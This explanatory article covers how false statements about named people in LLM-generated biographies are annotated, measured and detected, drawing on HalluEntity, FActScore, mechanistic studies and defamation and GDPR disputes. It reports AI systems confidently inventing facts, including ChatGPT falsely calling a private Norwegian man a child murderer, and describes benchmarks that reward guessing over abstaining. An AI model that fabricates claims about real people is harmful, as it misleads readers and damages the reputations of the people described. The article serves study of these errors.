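# Entity-level hallucinations in generated biographies: how factual errors about named people are annotated and detected

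## What a generated biography is and what "entity" means in it

A generated biography is an account of a real person's life written on request by a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large collection of writing. The request can be as short as "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and the answer is usually a few fluent paragraphs of dates, places, employers and prizes. Some of these details are true and some are false, but the tone is the same for both. Researchers who study the errors split the text into pieces they can check, label each one right or wrong, and test whether software can find the wrong ones.

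*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of biographies with the wrong parts marked, includes an answer from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. The answer begins, "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949, in Pensacola, Florida."

The sentence correctly describes Flaherty as an American actor, but its second half is wrong. His Internet Broadway Database (IBDB) page, *Lanny Flaherty*, lists his birth as July 27, 1942, in Pontotoc, Mississippi. The generated date is seven years off and the generated town is in the wrong state, but nothing in the wording shows where the errors begin.

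### How a model comes to write such a sentence

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the request and whatever it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and starts the cycle again. If the answer consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, its probability is the product of the single steps:

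$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

After "an American actor born on", most of the probability will fall on the names of months, because months usually follow those words in biographies. After "December" comes a number between 1 and 31, and then a plausible birth year for a working actor. The model doesn't look up a record of Flaherty's birth at any step. The kind of token that comes next can be nearly certain even when the specific month, day or year is close to a guess.

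The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns the distribution of language in a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fitting this distribution causes the errors, not producing text one token at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible, so a model can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training text.

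The test questions were about Kalai's own life. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because he was born in autumn. When ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, year and university. None of the answers had the correct title or year, and none of the models had searched the web.

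Many current systems use a search engine. The program sends it a query and gives the model the resulting pages along with the request. The model then generates its answer token by token, as before. The pages make the right date far more probable but don't guarantee it. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of statements in generated biographies that Wikipedia supported. Without search, InstructGPT reached 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which had a search engine and could in principle have copied the right Wikipedia page, reached 71.5%.

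Those numbers date from 2023 and don't describe current models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on the same biography prompts with browsing on and off. With browsing off, OpenAI found errors in 3.7% of the claims that gpt-5-thinking made, compared with 24.2% for the older o3. With browsing on, the rate for gpt-5-thinking was 1.0%. The 2023 and 2025 results are not exactly comparable, because people checked the claims against Wikipedia in 2023 and a model checked them against the open web in 2025. But the drop is so large that the change of checker probably doesn't explain all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial drop in factual errors compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, though it measured this on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, not on biographies specifically.

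### Why researchers chose biographies

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they wanted long answers that a person could check piece by piece. A biography makes specific claims that are mostly not matters of opinion, such as whether Flaherty was born in Pensacola. People also vary in nationality, profession and fame, so the same short prompt can test a model on both a head of state and someone with a four-line Wikipedia entry. Wikipedia covers people reasonably well, so a checker can look up the claims there. But when Min and colleagues read 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements, they found that five were subjective. One of these was a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which the system had copied from Wikipedia and presented as fact.

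### What counts as a hallucination

From here on, "hallucination" means fluent generated content that is false or has no support in any reliable source. This is close to everyday usage. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, a "plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm. Kalai and colleagues also call hallucinations plausible falsehoods, and add that they only slightly resemble human hallucination, which is a disorder of perception.

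*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival definition. It uses "factuality" for agreement with the facts and reserves "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the model's input or training data. If a summary contradicts the document that the user supplied, the hallucination is intrinsic. If an answer is inconsistent with the training data, and the user's input can neither support nor refute it, the hallucination is extrinsic. Under this definition, a model can be wrong without hallucinating. For example, Flaherty died in February 2024. If a model whose training data ends in 2023 now describes him as living, the statement is false but consistent with that data, so it would not count as a hallucination.

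*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. For generated biographies, the two definitions differ less than they seem to, because somebody checking a birth date will open much the same page under either. Outsiders seldom have a commercial model's training data to search, so Bang and colleagues themselves build their test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that the models were trained on it. The definitions give different results for facts that have changed since training and for mistakes that the model picked up from its training text. The broader definition counts both as errors, which suits a reader who cares more about when Flaherty was born than about where a wrong date came from.

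### Three things called "entity"

The literature on these errors uses "entity" in three ways, sometimes two of them in one paper.

"Entity" can mean the person written about, though "subject" is a clearer word for that person. Min and colleagues use "entity" as the placeholder for the name in their prompt template, and they call the 183 people they drew from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, "people entities". *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) uses the word in the same way when it asks ChatGPT for a brief Wikipedia article on each "entity" and then labels the article as a whole. So does research on the inner workings of models. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, cite work that found directions in a model's activations (the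 numbers it computes on the way to each token) that track whether the model "knows" an entity. An entity-level verdict in this sense judges whether the model "knows" Flaherty.

In language processing generally, a named entity is a name, date, place, organisation, title or number that identifies one particular thing. The sentence about Flaherty has three: his name, the date, and Pensacola, Florida. Obeso and colleagues use roughly this sense when they define entity-level hallucinations by example, as fabricated names, dates and citations. "Actor" is not a named entity, so a check limited to named entities would have missed the error if the model had called Flaherty a dentist.

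"Entity" can also mean the unit of a dataset, a short stretch of the original text that is individually labeled true or hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues split their biographies into what they call meaningful units, 1.63 words long on average, and call each one an entity, including "strategic thinking". In their data, 73.8% of the tokens belong to no named entity. Neutral words such as "he" and "on" count as not hallucinated, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025).

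"Entity-level hallucination" can describe three different measurements of one sentence, so a rate of wrong entities means little without knowing what was counted. If the entity is the person described, the answer about Flaherty is simply marked as containing errors. If only named entities count, two out of three are wrong. If "American" and "actor" are also labeled, two out of five are wrong, and the rate falls further with every "is" and "an" that the dataset includes.

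From here on, "entity" means a particular unit of the text, whether or not it is a name, and an entity-level error is an error located at such a unit. The boundaries of these units are not always clear. Obeso and colleagues found that their procedure for labelling entities sometimes marked a longer invented detail, such as "at his residence in San Diego" in a legal text.

### How to score a detector

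A detector scores each entity, with higher scores meant to indicate errors, and flags any entity whose score passes a threshold. Suppose a biography has 100 entities and 15 are wrong, which matches the 15% of entities that are hallucinated in HalluEntity, and the detector flags 20.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entities | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct entities | 11 | 74 | 85 |
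| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are deserved, here 9 of 20, or 45%. Recall is the share of wrong entities that the detector catches, 9 of 15, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of correct entities that it flags by mistake, 11 of 85, or about 13%. Plain accuracy is of little use, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 85 entities out of 100. (Factual precision is another matter: it describes the biography, as the share of its statements that a source supports, and not the detector.)

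A false positive rate that looks low can still mean that many flags are wrong. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling procedure, which combines a language model with web search, by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The procedure caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. If both rates held in a text where 15% of the entities were wrong, slightly more than half of all flags would be on correct entities, because correct entities would far outnumber wrong ones.

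All three numbers change with the threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore also report measures that cover every threshold and depend only on how the detector ranks the entities. Suppose a detector ranks five units of the Flaherty sentence from most to least suspicious: "December 18, 1949", "actor", "American", "Pensacola, Florida", "Lanny Flaherty". The date and the place are wrong.

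AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random wrong entity scores above a random correct one. Two wrong and three correct entities make six pairs. The wrong date scores above all three correct entities and the wrong place scores above only the name, so the wrong entity scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

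AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each wrong entity. The wrong date comes first, at a precision of 1 out of 1, and the wrong place comes fourth, at 2 out of 4, so the average is 0.75. On a long list, a detector that scores at random gets an AUPRC near the share of wrong items, which is 0.15 for HalluEntity, rather than a fixed 0.5. An AUPRC of 0.40 is therefore well above chance on HalluEntity, but would be below chance if half the entities were wrong.

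AUROC and AUPRC diverge when errors are rare. If the invented biography had 850 correct entities instead of 85, with the same 15 wrong ones and the same detection and false-alarm rates, the detector would raise 110 false flags alongside its 9 correct ones, and precision would drop from 45% to about 8%. AUROC would not change, because it compares one wrong entity with one correct one at a time, but AUPRC would fall. This is why Yeh and colleagues report both and stress the advantage of AUPRC, which ignores the correct entities that a detector rightly leaves unflagged. In their data, many of those are prepositions and conjunctions, so a detector can get a respectable AUROC partly by giving low scores to easy cases like the word "on".

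## Why false statements about named people form a class of their own

These measures don't require the text to be about a person; a detector could score the entities in a generated guide to volcanoes in the same way. The case for treating biographies separately rests on four claims: the facts of a life follow no pattern, a familiar name can keep a model from declining to answer, errors depend on how well known the subject is, and the errors affect a real person. A sceptic could accept all four and still see a wrong birthday as another example of models being unreliable on rare facts.

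### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues turn their point about birthdays into a theorem. They define an arbitrary fact as a question with a fixed set of possible answers, where the right answer is random and independent of the answers to other questions. Every question in the training text comes with either its right answer or "I don't know". Because the text contains no false statements, bad data can't explain the model's errors.

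The theorem uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question has an answer nowhere else in the collection. Einstein's birthday turns up in many places, while a retired dentist's may turn up only in an obituary. If $k$ of the $N$ examples are singletons, the rate is $s = k/N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of the trained model satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

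Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 if every question is about a birthday. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all answers it rates above $1/m$ and the share of the training text that those answers make up.

Suppose there are a billion examples and the singleton rate is 20%. The two fractions each subtract about half a percentage point, so a model with $\delta = 0$ will be wrong at least 18.9% of the time if questions come up as often as they do in the training text.

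The reasoning behind this bound uses an estimator of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, then roughly a fifth of the next draws will be items that haven't appeared before. The dentist with an obituary in the training text represents others whose obituaries are missing from it. The model can only guess those people's birthdays, but it need not forget the ones it has seen once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does no worse than the bound, apart from a small term that shrinks as $N$ grows, so the bound is close to exact.

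A model can avoid errors if $\delta$ is large, meaning that it is badly calibrated. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and responds "I don't know" to everything else avoids errors this way. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining. In post-training, developers adjust the base model with example answers and rewards, and they could teach it to decline to answer.

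Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how they are usually tested. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining to answer. They propose test instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, with $t/(1-t)$ points deducted for a mistake. At $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses 9 points, and a blind guess at a birthday scores about −9 on average.

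The theorem covers less of a biography than the birthday example suggests, because a person's name gives some clue to nationality and a profession gives some clue to likely employers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, also finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, which models have been notorious for inventing. A scholar's books appear in catalogues, reviews and other people's footnotes, so the theorem does not explain an invented title. Villages and lawsuits also have arbitrary facts, such as founding dates and docket numbers, but a biography packs an unusual number of them into a paragraph.

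### Familiar names, missing details

If a model declined whenever it lacked the fact, arbitrary facts would do little harm. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for what makes a model decline or guess. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, and asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. (They concede that this is crude, since a model can guess a fact about something it has no information on.)

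They then analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the list of numbers at each token as a sum of a few directions, many with a recognisable meaning. At the last token of a name, some directions were active almost exclusively for known items and others almost exclusively for unknown ones. "LeBron James" activated a direction for known items, while the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the title "20 Angry Men" activated one for unknown items.

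A pattern like this could be a by-product with no effect on the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues intervened. They added a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activations $x$ while the model processed the question:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

with $\alpha$ large enough to make the addition about twice as long as $x$ itself. On 100 questions about unknown items, the smaller Gemma chat model already declined some. With the unknown direction added, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers removed that direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply.

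Adding the known direction had a much smaller effect. It reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined. All the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. There is therefore good evidence that a sense of unfamiliarity causes refusal, but weaker evidence that a sense of familiarity prevents it, and the second claim is the one that matters for biographies.

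Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, give the second half a little more support. In that model, features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When researchers asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, whose name was unfamiliar to the model, it declined to answer. When they artificially strengthened the familiar-name features, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. They also asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model gave the title of a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some familiar-name features were weakly active on his name, and the model declined once the researchers suppressed those features enough.

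The Karpathy answer is the kind of error likely to appear in a generated biography. His name was familiar to the model but the list of his papers was not available, so the model produced a title that was plausible for his field. But the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal levels. Raising the unknown-name features also did not make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

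The gap between recognising a name and getting the facts right is easiest to see in small models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. In every model, a simple classifier reading the activations before the answer began could separate the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the number of famous athletes, of the 42, with five correct answers out of five was only 0, 2, 10 and 19, from the smallest model to the largest. Mostly the small models identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The judging was harsh and failed some answers just for hitting the length limit. A more lenient rubric gave 6, 16, 24 and 33.

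These models also gave only two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 answers, 840 of which were about athletes who don't exist. A familiar name can switch off refusal only in a model that has learned to refuse, so the mechanism in Gemma and Haiku can only explain errors in models with some training to decline.

Larger models show the same gap at a higher level. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for 200-word overviews of random Wikidata items. Each request named three details to include, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. Software checked whether the answer fitted the item at all, then checked the three details.

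| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong about the item as a whole | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 10.3% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4 | 9.3% | 10.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |

On average, the smallest models were wrong about the whole item in 55% of answers, compared with 12% for the large commercial models. The error rate for details fell less, from about 52% to 27%. Robertson and colleagues take this to mean that large models usually recognise the topic but lack precise facts about it. The items included paintings and businesses as well as people, and a detail the model left out counted as wrong, so the last column overstates the share of false statements. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

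*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether three newer models recognised public figures and invented names. The models recognised nearly all of the public figures, even those in the least-viewed third, and got gender and age right more than 97% of the time. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of the invented names. A model that claims to recognise an invented name no longer has the obvious reason to decline to write a biography, although the claim itself is not yet a false biography.

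### How fame changes the error rate

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that generated biographies had much higher factual precision when their subjects were better known. They grouped the subjects by how often each appeared in pretraining text. Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's statements about the most frequent group and 16% of those about the rarest. Precision also fell from the beginning of a biography to the end. Min and colleagues suggest this is because nationality and profession, which usually come first, are more common in the training text, and because early errors lead to later ones.

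Part of the difference between famous and obscure subjects may come from checking statements against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues reread 30 unsupported PerplexityAI statements and found seven that they could reject only after reading the whole page, often because a fact that should have been there was missing. Short pages leave out more true facts, so this test is more likely to reject true statements about obscure people. But that seems unlikely to explain a drop of 64 points.

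PerplexityAI's results are more surprising because it could search. Earlier studies of short answers had found that search made accuracy depend little on how rare the subject was. PerplexityAI's precision still fell by half between the best-known subjects and the rarest.

Fame also affects error rates in newer models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions about scientists, in which one candidate fitted the question and another did not. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT's error rate at its high setting was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest, while Claude's at its low setting was 17.4% and 34.2%. Errors were also less common when at least one candidate was in the top 1% by fame.

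The remaining errors seemed to come from specific associations. The model could answer with a scientist who had strong links to an institution, an award or a field, even when another condition in the question ruled that scientist out. This failure differs from having no information, and it can happen only with people the model has learned a good deal about.

The newest figures for whole biographies that compare results with and without browsing are OpenAI's for gpt-5-thinking, which got 3.7% of claims wrong without browsing and 1.0% with it. ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 contained about 35 statements each, and Wikipedia supported about 20 of them. At that length, gpt-5-thinking would make about one error per biography without browsing and about one in every three biographies with it.

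So models make fewer errors about well-known people, and recent models make fewer errors about everyone. It is harder to say whether readers are more likely to believe the errors that remain. Readers can easily tell that a biography with 15 mistakes is unreliable, but they have no reason to suspect a single wrong date in an otherwise accurate biography of a senator. Robertson and colleagues similarly argue that their stronger models create a false sense of reliability, because about 40% of those models' answers had exactly one wrong detail. But they didn't test how readers responded. A senator's birth date is also much easier to check than a dentist's, so readers who check may be less likely to believe errors about senators.

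### The people described

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, Norway, calls himself a "regular person" and has no public profile, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. He asked ChatGPT who he was. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes part of the answer, according to which his two sons, aged 7 and 10, died in a pond near their home in December 2020. Fortune (2025) reported that the answer also included claims that he had murdered both boys, tried to kill a third son and received a 21-year prison sentence.

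None of this happened. But ChatGPT correctly gave the number and sex of Holmen's children and his home town, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

noyb (2025), a digital rights group in Vienna, complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT. The Irish regulator had taken the lead by the end of June 2025, and 20 months after the filing noyb still listed the case as pending.

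In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary stated that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued over the statement and lost. His lawyers' *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* describes the case that ChatGPT produced, "Gottlieb v. Walters", as nonexistent.

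A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. She found no negligence and no actual malice, which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is. The ABA Journal notes that the journalist had seen warnings about possible errors, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters failed to show that the journalist believed the summary. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the judge also considered what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have concluded. A Taiwanese review of such disputes, 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), had found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026.

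The decision is closely tied to the facts of the case. This reader knew the subject and had reason to doubt the answer, but a stranger who looks up Holmen before renting him a flat might have neither advantage.

Two suits against Google have progressed further. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, had produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes the judge calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

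The other suit concerns a system that searches. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative and whose story became a television drama, is suing over AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that a summary described Keene as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not contain that claim. It also alleges that false summaries continued into late September 2026. A judge had let part of the case proceed that month. The allegations remain unproven, but if they are true, search made the error worse by attaching a respectable source to it.

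An older dispute shows how a person's real connection to an event can lead to a damaging falsehood. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, objected in 2023 that ChatGPT had described him as going to prison over a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. His lawyers sent OpenAI a warning, but according to 蕃新聞 he never sued.

False statements can also harm companies. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over a summary containing the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Any subject with a name and a reputation can have a defamation claim, but a GDPR complaint like Holmen's is open only to people, because the regulation protects data about individuals. The GDPR also covers private people whom almost nobody looks up, and an average error rate is little comfort to them.

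### Whether rare knowledge explains it all

Research on mechanisms mostly supports the sceptical view that models get facts wrong when those facts are rare in the training text, and that people are merely a convenient example. The singleton argument applies to any arbitrary fact. The directions that Ferrando and colleagues found respond to films and songs as well as to players, and Brzezinka trained a classifier on one type of name and used it on another with little loss, as long as the question had the same wording. Nobody in this work found a mechanism that operates only on people.

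Rarity doesn't explain every error. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traces a handful of confident mistakes through the layers of a model. In some, the model had no memory of the answer, which rarity could explain. In others, on well-known topics such as Waterloo or the 1968 Nobel Prize, the late layers suppressed the true answer, and the model gave a false one with a probability of at least 97%. A few case studies can't establish how common each kind is, but they show that a model can make confident mistakes even on familiar topics.

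Post-training can also create errors. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models to reason through questions before answering, and rewarded them when the final answer was correct. The reward applied to the whole chain of reasoning, including any false statements in it. Atmakuru and Goyal collected these false statements, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tested the model again at later points in training.

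The models chose their own earlier falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often than before on average, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for false statements on questions outside the training set. Retracting the false statement later in the reasoning made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain on questions about these statements, especially the hardest ones. A question about an obscure person's employer would be hard in this way, although Atmakuru and Goyal used trivia and reading comprehension, not biographies. They caution that picking a falsehood from a list is different from producing it unprompted.

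These findings weaken the claim that rarity is the only cause, but they don't show that errors about people have a cause of their own, since suppressed answers and rewarded falsehoods can affect any topic. The reasons for treating these errors as a separate class are practical. A biography is dense with arbitrary facts, people share names more often than volcanoes do, and the subject may have a legal right to a correction. To use that right, Holmen has to identify the false statements in an answer that was correct about his town and his children, and a single verdict on the whole answer would not show which statements were false.

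## The atomic fact and the share of facts supported

Judging an answer sentence by sentence is more precise than giving it a single verdict, but often still too coarse. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore judged atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The opening sentence about Lanny Flaherty contains at least four atomic facts. It correctly describes him as American and an actor, but gives the wrong birth date (December 18, 1949) and the wrong birthplace (Pensacola, Florida).

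### The formula and its assumptions

FActScore is the share of atomic facts that a chosen reference source supports. For a biography $y$ with the list of atomic facts $\mathcal{A}_y$ and a reference source $C$,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a].$$

The Flaherty sentence scores 2 out of 4, or 50%. The score of a model $M$ is the average over the prompts $x$ that it answers:

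$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,].$$

The condition after the bar excludes every request that the model declines. A model that writes only about celebrities is therefore not penalized for declining the rest, and its score probably rises.

Min and colleagues assume that there is no debate about whether the source supports a fact, that all facts have the same weight, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They think these assumptions fit biographies checked against Wikipedia reasonably well.

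### How people labelled the facts

To choose the 183 subjects, Min and colleagues sorted people with a Wikipedia page into 20 groups, by five levels of fame and four regions of the world, and sampled evenly across the groups. They then asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each subject.

InstructGPT first split each biography into atomic facts, and human annotators revised the results. They split its facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so what counts as "one piece of information" is partly subjective. Other freelancers, experienced in fact-checking, then labelled each fact as Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. The work cost $4 per biography. Two people labelled the same facts in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in PerplexityAI's.

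About 70% of the disagreements came from facts whose support was debatable. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, but the metal detector he is known for already existed. Wikipedia also gave two different years for the start of Tim Fischer's term as ambassador to the Holy See. Such cases break the first and third assumptions, though the agreement rates suggest that they are uncommon in biographies.

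Annotators mark a fact as "irrelevant" if it is unrelated to the request or depends on an earlier false fact. One generated sentence, which said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows, was split into eight atomic facts. The annotators found support for four, including "ASAP is a TV show". They rejected the claims that she had appeared in the other two shows, and marked the statements that these were TV shows as irrelevant. The sentence scores 4 out of 8 because irrelevant facts still count toward the total.

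Excluding the irrelevant facts would raise InstructGPT's 2023 score from 42.5% to about 49%, ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%, and PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to about 85%. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so part of its apparent error rate came from off-topic text rather than false statements about the person.

### The automatic estimator

At $4 a biography, nobody would check thousands of them by hand. Min and colleagues built an estimator that works as follows:

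1. A program divides the biography into sentences, and InstructGPT rewrites each one as atomic facts.
2. For each fact, a search program picks the five most relevant passages from the subject's Wikipedia page.
3. An evaluator, which is another language model, receives the passages and the fact with the question "True or False?". The estimator compares the probabilities of the two answers, or reads the answer if the model doesn't reveal probabilities.
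4. In some versions, a second model hides each token of the fact in turn and computes how likely the hidden token is, given the text of Wikipedia. If the average is too low, the fact counts as unsupported whatever the evaluator answered.
5. The estimated score is the share of facts that pass.

The fourth step helps when the evaluator ignores the passages. Given "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", the evaluator answered "True", apparently because of the name. The token check rejected the fact based on a passage describing Oboh as a Canadian architect.

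Min and colleagues report that the estimator comes within 2 percentage points of the human score, but only with the best version for each system. The version with a small LLaMA model and the token check was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT's biographies and by 9.9 for PerplexityAI's. The version with ChatGPT as the evaluator and no token check was off by 6.8 points for ChatGPT's biographies and by 0.8 for PerplexityAI's. Someone measuring a new system can't know in advance which version to trust, so they recommend running both.

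The average score can be exactly right even when some verdicts on individual facts are wrong, because accepting a false fact and rejecting a true one cancel out. Suppose Wikipedia supports 14 of the 20 facts in a biography, so the true score is 70%.

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts caught | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Supported facts wrongly rejected | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
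| Estimated score | 70% | 80% |
| Error in the score | 0 points | 10 points |
| F1 for unsupported facts | 50% | 80% |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Estimator A gets the share of supported facts exactly right, but half of the facts it rejects are supported, and it misses half of the unsupported ones. Estimator B is better at identifying unsupported facts but worse at estimating the share.

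The real estimators behaved similarly. On PerplexityAI's biographies, the small LLaMA model without the token check estimated that 71.6% of facts were supported, almost exactly the human figure, but its F1 on unsupported facts was only 51.1%. On ChatGPT's, the version off by 0.4 points had an F1 of 70.5%, and the one off by 6.8 points had 80.2%. An estimator with a small error is good for comparing systems, but the version with the larger error would be better for finding false statements about someone like Holmen.

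Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the estimator with open models instead of commercial ones. They first had four models check facts that people had already split and labelled. Google's Gemma came closest overall, with errors of 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points for the three systems, while Olmo's scores were 11 to 25 points too high for every system. Olmo was good at splitting text into facts, so the final version uses it for that step and Gemma for checking.

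Across biographies from ten models, the open version's scores correlate at over 0.99 with those of both original estimators, but the absolute scores differ. GPT-4 scores 73.1% or 59.9% with the two original versions and 50.1% with the open one. A FActScore therefore means little unless one knows which estimator produced it. The splitting step may matter as much as the checking. ChatGPT scored 60.0% when Gemma checked facts that people had split, but 46.5% with the full pipeline, though this comparison is loose because the two tests used different subjects.

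### What splitting loses

Researchers have no agreed rule for how finely to split a biography into atomic facts. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method.

Splitting can also remove the context needed to understand a fact. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that FActScore's method turned part of a Flaherty biography into "His notable film credits include The Game," which doesn't identify whom "his" refers to. FActScore can still check this sentence because it searches only the subject's own page, but the missing name would be a problem for a checker that searches the web.

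Adding the name doesn't always identify the person. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer who shares her name with a medallist at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If a biography of the footballer includes the medal, the atomic fact "Ann Jansson won a medal" looks true to a checker that finds the other woman's page.

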